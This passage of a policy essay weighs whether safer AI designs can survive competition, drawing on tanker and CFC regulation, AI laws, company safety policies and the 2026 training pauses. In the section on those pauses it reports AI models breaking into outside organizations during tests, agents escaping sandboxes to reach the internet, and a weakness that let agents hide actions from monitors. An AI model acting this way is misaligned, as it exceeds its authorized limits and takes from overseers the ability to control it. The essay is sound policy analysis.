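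This makes some alarming comparisons less informative than they look. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models trailed US models by 3% on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May. But a percentage gap in scores can't be converted directly into months, and leading models may all score well on a benchmark too easy to separate them.

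Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled leading American models on key benchmarks, but those benchmarks didn't measure the cyber capabilities Amodei meant. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test of 41 software vulnerabilities, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best models achieved on about 20.

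K3's position also changed quickly, falling from third to ninth in one global ranking in about two months, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A developer can't safely plan a delay around a single month's ranking, so it would be sensible to keep a few months in reserve.

David Sacks took K3 as evidence that the United States can't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The model supports his argument only if a rule delays US developers by more time than foreign developers trail them.

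A lead also doesn't prevent the rival's system from doing harm when it arrives. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. For example, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. GLM-5.3 was then six to seven months behind the leaders on cyber tasks.

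### Whether controls and security can lengthen a lead

The example assumes that export controls and security add four months to the foreign gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) helps explain how they might. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A developer with so much less can try to make up for it in three ways:

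- It can invent better methods. The essay sees no reason to expect poorer developers to do this faster, because testing new ideas takes computing power too.
- It can copy the leaders' methods. Academics came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But even a developer who understood a new method immediately might need another three months for its own training run.
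- It can train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which people loosely call distillation. The essay's tentative guess is that this narrows a tenfold disadvantage several times but doesn't eliminate it.

Export controls preserve the gap in computing power, while security and restricted access make distillation harder. According to The Korea Times, three American security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through distillation. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

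The best available estimate of the combined effect comes from journalism rather than measurement. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter American rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, along with better defenses against distillation, could widen the gap from between three and six months to about nine. That would be an increase of three to six months, so four is at least a reasonable assumption.

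The increase might not last. Epoch AI thinks the gap probably won't narrow much for two or three years but is less sure after that, because Chinese developers can smuggle or rent chips and China may catch up in making its own. According to the Bloomberg analysis in Mint's report, China has progressed partly because its developers are good at adapting models to domestic hardware, which could weaken the effect of the restrictions. Export controls may therefore be enough for a design that needs an extra year soon, but they are unreliable for one that will need it in 2035.

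Distillation also affects how much of its lead the leader loses during a delay. In the model, a rival keeps its pace while the leader works on safety, but a rival that learns from the leader's models has less to learn when no new ones appear. If the rival slowed to 80% of its usual pace, a nine-month delay would reduce the lead by only 7.2 months. The leader in the example would then stay just ahead under the domestic rule alone, instead of falling a month behind.

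A company that keeps its best model to itself gives rivals nothing to copy, but it also earns nothing from selling the model. It loses that revenue in addition to the performance it gives up.

### When the tax is highest

So far the delay and the lost earnings have been fixed numbers. But the safety tax probably peaks partway through a technology's development, as Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* explains. A weak technology needs little safety work because it can't do much harm. A mature one needs a steady amount because there is nothing important left to discover about making it safe. In between, developers have to do the research to find safe methods as well as apply them.

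Suppose developers will voluntarily spend 10% as much on safety as on capability. If the safety tax (the percentage they need to spend) is 3% for today's systems, rises to 30% for much more powerful ones and later settles at 5%, a rule is necessary only while the tax exceeds 10%. But if the tax settles at 15%, the rule has to be permanent, because competition will keep pushing developers back toward 10%.

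Cotton-Barratt lists four things that determine how hard it is to coordinate on enough safety spending, in what he guesses is their order of importance: how high the safety tax peaks, how sudden the peak is, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles. A tax that never exceeded 0.1% would be fairly easy to pay, while one that reached 1,000 times the spending on capability would need very serious coordination.

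A sudden rise in the tax is hard to meet because the tax is a ratio of total safety spending to total capability spending. Suppose developers have spent 100 on capability and 10 on safety, which is enough while the tax is 10%. They then spend another 20 on capability, and the tax doubles to 20%. They now need a safety total of 24, so they must spend 14 more on safety during this period, or 70% of what they spend on capability. A rule that set safety spending at 20% of new capability spending would add only 4, leaving them 10 short.

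Developers can spread this out by spending more on safety beforehand. If they had already spent 20, they would need only four more. This is a good argument for a rule that starts before the peak. But Cotton-Barratt points out that some safety work may be possible only once a certain level of capability exists, and some may take time no matter how much anyone spends.

The peak is also hard to locate in advance. *Safety tax functions* replaces the single line between safe and unsafe with contours, each showing the spending needed to keep risk below a certain level. For a well-understood technology, the contours are usually close together, so a little more spending makes it much safer. For AI, they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A government that required 10% would then have little idea what risk it had accepted. Tying the requirement to what the systems can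 do and to evidence that they are safe would work better than setting a date or a fixed percentage.

A long peak also uses up the lead. The developer with a 12-month lead has three months left after its nine-month delay. If the next generation of systems needs another four months of safety work, the developer falls behind, even though each delay is shorter than the original lead. The treaty's 30 months would cover both delays and leave 17. A domestic rule with export controls might therefore be enough for a short peak, while a long one would require an agreement between countries.

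Cotton-Barratt also raises the possibility that the most advanced systems need higher standards than other systems. A rule that covered only the most advanced systems would cost less and be easier to pass. But it would exempt developers just below the threshold, and if they were four months behind, they would become the closest rivals not bound by the rule. The rule would have to cover them before they caught up.

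### Beating a rival and being useful enough

Many customers don't need the best system. The head of one software company told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer said that for many routine tasks the cheaper models were fast and capable enough, and could cost up to 50 times less. A product can therefore be months behind the leaders and still be well worth using. This suggests that a safe design may be able to compete even if it is less capable, but would find it harder if it were much more expensive to run.

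Rules can lower the standard for a safe design from beating a rival to being useful enough to cover its costs, but no further. Suppose each product in the performance example costs 50 to build and run. With no penalty on the less safe product, the safe one has to earn 100 to compete. As the expected penalty rises, that figure falls until it reaches 50. A safe product that earns only 40 loses money even if the government has banned every alternative, so companies will build nothing, the same outcome as Hubinger's "do nothing" proposal. A subsidy could keep the product on sale, but it wouldn't make people want it.

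A safe design also has to help solve the remaining safety problems, unless people can solve them unaided before a rival not bound by the rules arrives. Suppose researchers would need three years on their own. In the treaty example, they have 21 months after the safe system is ready, so the system has to make their work about 1.7 times as fast. With only a domestic rule and export controls, they have three months, so it has to make their work 12 times as fast.

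Commercial success doesn't guarantee this kind of help. STEM AI might earn a fortune from new medicines and materials without speeding up alignment research. A modest system that helps people understand other AI systems could be more useful to them than you would expect from its sales.

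## What happened when other industries had to adopt a costlier safe design

Governments have made some industries replace a cheap, dangerous product with a safer, more expensive one. In two well-documented cases, they required oil tankers to have double hulls and phased out CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Both rules held despite strong commercial competition, but they relied on conditions that AI only partly meets.

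### Double-hulled tankers

A double-hulled tanker has a second wall around its cargo, so an accident that breaks the outer hull may not spill any oil. Shipbuilders already knew how to build double hulls in 1990, but only 4% of the world's tankers had them, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a review for the US Coast Guard.

The National Research Council estimated that a double-hulled tanker cost 9 to 17% more to build and 5 to 13% more to run than a single-hulled one. In the largest class, a double-hulled tanker cost $80.5 million and a single-hulled one $70 million. Brokers told the Council that charterers preferred a better ship if the price was the same. Where double-hulled tankers earned a premium, it was too small to pay for building them. Owners had little money to spare, since modern tankers had earned less than they cost in 16 of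 the previous 20 years.

These are the conditions in which Jan Leike thought a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive. But the same cost is small for customers. Double hulls for the whole world fleet would add about $1.5 billion a year, or 10 cents a barrel, which was 0.5 to 1% of the price of delivered oil. No owner could charge the extra 10 cents while rivals offered the old price, but the whole industry could if every owner had to buy double-hulled ships.

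In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on new tankers trading to the United States and set a timetable for excluding older tankers without them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Double Hulls, Double Bottoms* (1990), a trade-press comment, had urged Congress to wait a few months for a scientific study, and put the cost of refitting every existing tanker at $16.6 billion. The study came out in March 1991 and compared 17 designs. Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991) reported its finding that no design was best in every accident, but that the double hull, which Congress had already required, was among the best value.

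### How an American rule became an international one

Until then, countries had mostly set tanker rules together through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, but this time the United States acted alone. It could do so because it accounted for about 30% of the oil moved by sea, and foreign-owned or foreign-registered ships carried more than 99% of its seaborne crude imports, according to the National Research Council. Shipowners anywhere who wanted that business had to meet the American standard.

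In November 1990, three months after the act passed, the United States proposed a similar rule to the IMO. Member states adopted one in 1992 by amending MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* explains that they phased it in over many years because shipyards couldn't replace every tanker at once. They shortened the timetable after the *Erika* sank off France in 1999, and again after the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002. Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Accelerated Single-Hull Tanker Phase-Out* (2003) gives the final dates.

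| Decision | New tankers | Existing single-hulled tankers |
|---|---|---|
| US act, 1990 | Double hull if ordered after June 1990 | Start leaving US trade in 1995; excluded after 2010, or 2015 for some uses |
| MARPOL, 1992 | Double hull or approved equivalent if ordered after 6 July 1993 | Convert or retire by age 30 at the latest |
| MARPOL, 2001 | No change | Faster timetable, ending in 2015 |
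| MARPOL, 2003 | No change | Oldest type out by 2005, the rest by 2010, with some exceptions |

The American timetable tightened over time, with the National Research Council listing an age limit for the largest single-hulled ships of 28 years in 1995, falling to 23 by 2000. But the act only kept old ships out of American trade. Their owners could still use them elsewhere, so the international rule was needed to retire them. According to Transport Canada, the changes after the *Erika* brought that rule closer to the American one. Steamship Mutual (2003), a shipping insurer, reported that the 15 members of the European Union then pressed for a faster timetable in April 2003. The international timetable therefore took about 13 years, and two more major spills, to catch up.

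### Whether double hulls reduced spills

No tanker or barge spilled more than a million gallons in American waters between 1991 and 1995, the first such period since records began in 1973. The double-hull rule can't explain this, because it didn't force any ships to retire until 1995. The National Research Council credited several other changes, including better inspections and the Oil Pollution Act's tougher liability rules, which made owners more aware of what a spill could cost them.

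Later evidence supports the double-hull design. *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) found that double hulls reduced the average spill size by 62% for tanker ships and 20% for barges in accidents that the Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008. *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (Homan and Steiner, 2008) studied American spills from 1976 to 2004 and found that liability and double hulls each reduced their number. Its result is less direct because it had to use data on the world's tankers instead of the ships that visited the United States.

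ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* counts 358 tanker spills of at least seven tonnes worldwide in the 1990s, 181 in the 2000s and 63 in the 2010s. But the decline began in the 1970s, when almost no tanker had a double hull.

A rule can last without being worth its cost. In *The economics of double-hulled tankers*, Brown and Savage (1996) estimated that the benefits of the American double-hull requirement were most likely only 20% of its costs. The two cases in this section therefore show that governments can make a costlier design the standard, but not that they always should.

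The rule also produced some bad ships. Many new double-hulled tankers had no wall down the middle, so each cargo tank ran the full width of the ship. The National Research Council calculated that these ships would spill about twice as much oil on average as double-hulled ships with a dividing wall. In the most extreme spills, they would do worse than older single-hulled ships. Four of the 19 double-hulled designs the Council examined could become unstable while loading or unloading. All four lacked the dividing wall, yet they complied with the design rules, which regulators had originally written for single hulls. The Council recommended judging new designs by how much oil they were likely to spill.

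### Why the tanker rule held

The double-hull rule held even though the world had about 3,000 tankers and the largest owner controlled less than 5% of the supply. It held because a tanker earns money by delivering oil to a port, and the port's government can turn it away. Under MARPOL, a country can refuse entry to a single-hulled tanker carrying heavy oil even if the country where the ship is registered has exempted it. An owner also can't hide a missing second hull or install one just for an inspection.

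Exceptions weakened this control. The American act let single-hulled tankers unload at an offshore port, or into smaller ships at sea, until 2015. The National Research Council concluded that this exemption, together with a loading method that MARPOL accepted for older ships, had "virtually nullified" the age limit for many of the largest single-hulled tankers.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

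In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed broad restrictions and argued that the science was too uncertain. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) describes how the company looked for substitutes in the 1970s, then cut back the work around 1980. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal, and new rules had come to seem less likely.

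By 1986, an international agreement to limit CFCs looked likely. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and American producers endorsed international limits. In early March 1988, DuPont still refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase them out.

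DuPont therefore changed its position before the substitutes were on sale. The prospect of a rule made the substitutes worth developing, and companies with a head start could expect to profit from a ban on the cheaper product. However, DuPont's chemists already had promising candidates, which they still had to test for toxicity and find ways to make in bulk.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in 1989. At first it required only a freeze on CFCs, followed by a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. As substitutes improved, governments agreed in 1990 to end production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

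Article 4 of the protocol required members to ban CFC imports from countries that stayed out, starting in 1990, and a 1990 amendment added a ban on exports to them from 1993. Members could exempt an outsider that showed it was meeting the limits. Each country that joined made staying out more costly, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with. In 1990, members also agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both wanted the money as well as the trade, so nobody can say exactly how much the trade restrictions contributed to their decisions.

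### The CFC-11 violation

Reported production of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, had been close to zero since 2006, so its concentration in the atmosphere should have kept falling steadily. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and that old foam and refrigerators didn't explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

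The measurements also pointed to a source in the northern hemisphere, because the difference in concentration between the two hemispheres had grown. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), by Matthew Rigby and colleagues, used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas because it was cheaper.

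China stepped up inspections and enforcement. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their average for 2008 to 2012.

The treaty's members caught a serious violation and it stopped, which is rare in international agreements. But the violation went undetected for about six years. Official production reports missed it, and scientists found it by measuring the air. The rest of the increase was harder to trace because large parts of the world had no monitoring station close enough to locate a source.

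### Which conditions hold for AI

Few companies train the most capable AI models, just as few made CFCs, and the AI companies depend on even fewer chipmakers. This makes a rule for AI easier to negotiate and enforce than the one for tankers. But anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it for download, whereas every additional tonne of CFCs had to come from a factory.

Governments could also use their control over access to large markets to regulate AI products, much as the United States did with tankers. But this only influences developers who want to sell their systems. A single-hulled tanker is worthless if no port admits it, while an AI system that no country allows on the market can still do research for its owner or help a government plan a cyberattack. To address these uses, a rule has to cover training and internal use as well as sales.

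Violations are harder to detect in AI. An inspector can look at a ship's hull, and CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where any country can measure it. Large AI training runs need data centers that are hard to hide, so states could check some limits on computing power. But two models trained in identical buildings might differ greatly in safety, and outsiders have no simple way to measure which one is aligned.

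The biggest difference is that nobody has a proven safe design for advanced AI. Congress chose the double hull before the scientific comparison was finished, but double-hulled ships were already at sea, and engineers could calculate how much oil each design would spill. Hubinger's 11 designs are still only proposals, and nobody can do the equivalent calculation for any of them. If a law required one of them today, developers might comply without making their systems safe, as happened with the tankers that had undivided tanks. Regulators could find that problem in tankers by analyzing ship designs, but they might find it in AI only after an accident.

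A rule would give AI developers a reason to look for a safe design, as the prospect of regulation revived DuPont's research. But DuPont could estimate that it needed about five years, and no AI developer can estimate with much confidence how long finding a safe design would take. Until someone finds one that works, governments can require tests, forbid particular behavior or limit how capable systems become. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for starting with limits that companies can meet and tightening them as better methods appear.

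Cheating on AI safety could also bring a much larger reward. An owner who ordered one more big single-hulled tanker saved about $10 million, and a foam company that used CFC-11 saved on materials, but neither gained the power to shut out its rivals for good. If the first developer of superintelligent AI can shut out its rivals for good, a penalty that arrives six years later is useless. Six years is about ten times the average gap between Chinese and American models.

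Being first may not matter much, since newer AI models have usually overtaken the leading one within months. If that continues, AI would be more like shipping, where a penalty that comes late still makes cheating unprofitable. But people still largely direct today's systems, and a lead could last much longer once AI can do most of the work of improving itself.

The tanker rules also became stricter only after oil spills from the *Exxon Valdez*, the *Erika* and the *Prestige* badly damaged coastlines. Governments were still there afterward to change the law. Legislators can learn to regulate AI this way only if its early accidents are serious enough to make them act and small enough to recover from.

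## What current AI laws and company commitments have changed

Rules made tanker owners and CFC producers give up a cheaper product. The main AI laws don't yet force AI companies to do the same, although one lets regulators take a model off the market. AI companies have sometimes slowed down anyway, and some state in their policies that they would do more if their rivals did too.

### What the laws require

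The European Union's AI Act requires every developer of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

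The duty to reduce risk comes closest to requiring a safer design, because a developer might have to change a model or hold it back. But the Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which each company sets its own risk limits and commits not to go ahead with a model that exceeds them, so a company with loose limits can comply without giving up much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

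California passed the first American state law on frontier models (the most capable ones), and New York and Illinois followed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It penalizes companies that break their frameworks, but companies write the frameworks themselves, can change them if they publish their reasons, and face no penalty for promising little.

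New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. The legislature's first version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban, which was the provision most likely to make a developer choose a slower or more expensive design.

### Why market access matters more than the fine

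The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. In the earlier example, the less safe product earned 100 and the safe one 70, so the penalty had to exceed 60 if the authorities caught half of all violations. For a company with annual revenue of 100, a 3% fine is 3. A 50% chance of paying it is an expected cost of 1.5, which the company would accept to earn another 30.

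The maximum fine depends on the whole company's turnover, so it could deter a conglomerate but hardly affect a company that sells little besides AI. For example, if the less safe product brings in only 5% of a company's revenue, total revenue is 2,000 and the maximum fine is 60, which is exactly the break-even point.

California's penalties are smaller still, at up to $1 million per violation. Even for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue.

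The AI Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Suppose the company with a revenue of 100 earns 25 of it in the EU. A 50% chance of losing that market is an expected loss of 12.5, more than eight times the expected fine. Together, the expected fine and the expected loss of sales mean the safe product must earn 86 instead of 100 to compete. The safe product in the example still falls short at 70, but one that earned 90 would now be the better choice.

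One market's rules could therefore protect a safe design that is slightly less competitive than its rivals, but they are not enough to protect one that is much less competitive. The regulatory threat would grow if other large markets adopted similar rules, and shrink if investigations were slow.

### What companies promise if their rivals act too

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its main safety policy. The research organization GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that some of Anthropic's former commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry.

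The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, has been in force since July. It justifies the change with the argument behind the competitiveness test, and adds that a developer pausing alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. For example, if AI could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans, acting alone, to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and help governments plan how to detect such threats. It recommends that the industry go further, until even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal a model. The difference roughly indicates how much safety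 Anthropic believes it can't promise alone.

Rules and coordination could make the recommended safeguards cheaper, as well as help developers bear the cost. Anthropic would base the required level of security on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, so companies inside the regime wouldn't have to guard against theft by one another.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay because of what its competitors are doing. The first two commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could either replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost or speed up AI research enough to double the usual pace of progress.

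| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary |
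| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first commitment is almost Hubinger's training test as company policy, since Anthropic will use its lead for safety but won't delay beyond it. The second allows a longer delay because the competitors are being careful too. Neither covers a careless competitor close behind, which is the situation the competitiveness test assumes. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

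The second commitment also requires strong evidence about what competitors are doing, which disclosure laws could help provide even though their penalties are small. If the reports California requires are detailed enough to show that every leading developer is careful, they could trigger a commitment to delay that the law itself doesn't impose.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, starts from firmer requirements but allows exceptions. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. But OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also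 keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This reasoning is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a competitor's model already gives anyone dangerous instructions, OpenAI protects people less by refusing to give the same ones. But a competitor's carelessness doesn't make an escaped OpenAI model any less dangerous. The exception may also change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

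Google DeepMind similarly argued in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It said its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers did the same.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, although no law required it. The first pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason: early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

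OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and held back its largest planned run of this kind (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). Its models had broken into outside organizations during badly configured tests.

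| Company | Action | Date | Length | Preceding event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning meant for models it would release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in; signs of Critical capability in Astra |
| OpenAI | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | At least ten days | Same |
| Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks | Break-ins during testing |
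| OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Open-ended | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests |
| Anthropic | Delayed training of its next model | Announced 30 November | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei |

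OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defenses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and that OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses.

The work wasn't complete, though. In October, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

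These repairs concern containment, or keeping a model where its developers put it. OpenAI admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on containment during training. A pause of a few weeks can be long enough to fix software vulnerabilities, but probably not to develop a new alignment method.

Some of the changes will cost OpenAI more over time than the pauses did. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It acknowledges that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This is an alignment tax in Leike's sense, and twice the 10% that he thought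 might be prohibitive in a highly competitive market. But his 10% referred to a loss of performance, which customers notice, while a company can absorb the cost of monitoring and sell the same product.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was transferring more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

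### Can companies afford more restraint than the race model predicts?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down within a few weeks of each other without a binding agreement, although in Armstrong and colleagues' model a bitter rival has a strong incentive to overtake a developer that slows down. Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% after the company announced its six-week delay. Investors would probably have sold if they had expected the delay to make Anthropic lose the race.

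The share price is weak evidence, however. Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than a month, and over the weekend before the announcement, unconfirmed rumors had spread that it had found a way to break encryption. Investors may have been reacting to those rumors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives a more general reason to expect restraint. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works as he describes, being careful helps a company hire, which offsets part of the alignment tax.

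Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence. He considers the standard at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think this is a good bargain. Even if he is wrong about the standard, competition for staff rewards only the practices that applicants know and care about.

The pauses also fit the race model better than they first appear to. The model predicts that when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader will be as careful as its lead allows. OpenAI's 11-day pause would use less than a quarter of the seven weeks that an AI model typically spends in first place, and Anthropic's six-week pause would leave one week if the company doesn't extend it. When two rivals pause at about the same time, each also loses less ground than it would by pausing alone.

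All but one of the pauses also followed an incident or a bad test result. A model that breaks out of its developer's systems is a commercial problem as well as a danger, so a company might fix it even if it cared only about its customers. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for the more optimistic reading, because OpenAI gave up a planned release and set no end date for the delay. It was still holding the model back on 18 November, just over seven weeks after news of the delay came out. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product.

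In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI described the September pause as a real competitive setback. The company has an interest in emphasizing that setback because it wants shared standards. Still, the record suggests that a leading company will accept a few weeks' delay and a moderate increase in computing costs without a law requiring it. A safe design that needs no more than that may already be competitive enough. No company has yet accepted a nine-month delay on its own, or replaced its agents with something like Microscope AI.

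### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Companies could accept longer delays if they coordinated them. Amodei proposed steps toward this on 12 September in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for companies to let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-level access, for democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call the same day.

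Nine days later, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit that accused the four companies of harming paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development.

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can delay its own model, but competitors who agree to delay theirs may look like a cartel restricting output. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could also see such an agreement as a way to slow innovation. An existing law that covers some joint research gives only partial protection, so the firm considers government involvement important.

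Loupia's report for the French site Clubic, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026), found that lawyers disagree about whether AI companies can legally agree to slow down. It also describes a precedent in which the EU fined carmakers for agreeing not to do better than emissions rules required. Companies can therefore break competition law by jointly holding back a technology, even when each of them meets the legal standard. But the carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm. AI companies would have a much better justification because they would be holding back capability to reduce harm, though a court might not accept it.

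Many officials doubt that companies need the antitrust waiver Amodei has asked for. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

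Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, and that the law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety. His first point is true of any single product, but it doesn't address whether safe products can compete with less safe ones.

How much competition law limits cooperation between AI companies depends on what they agree to do. In 2014, American antitrust authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's article considers that guidance a useful model for sharing safety information, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or on release dates. Competition law is therefore more of an obstacle to companies agreeing to bear the alignment tax together than to their reducing it through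 shared research.

Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. Its current antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has invited frontier developers to discuss their concerns. A legal requirement would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

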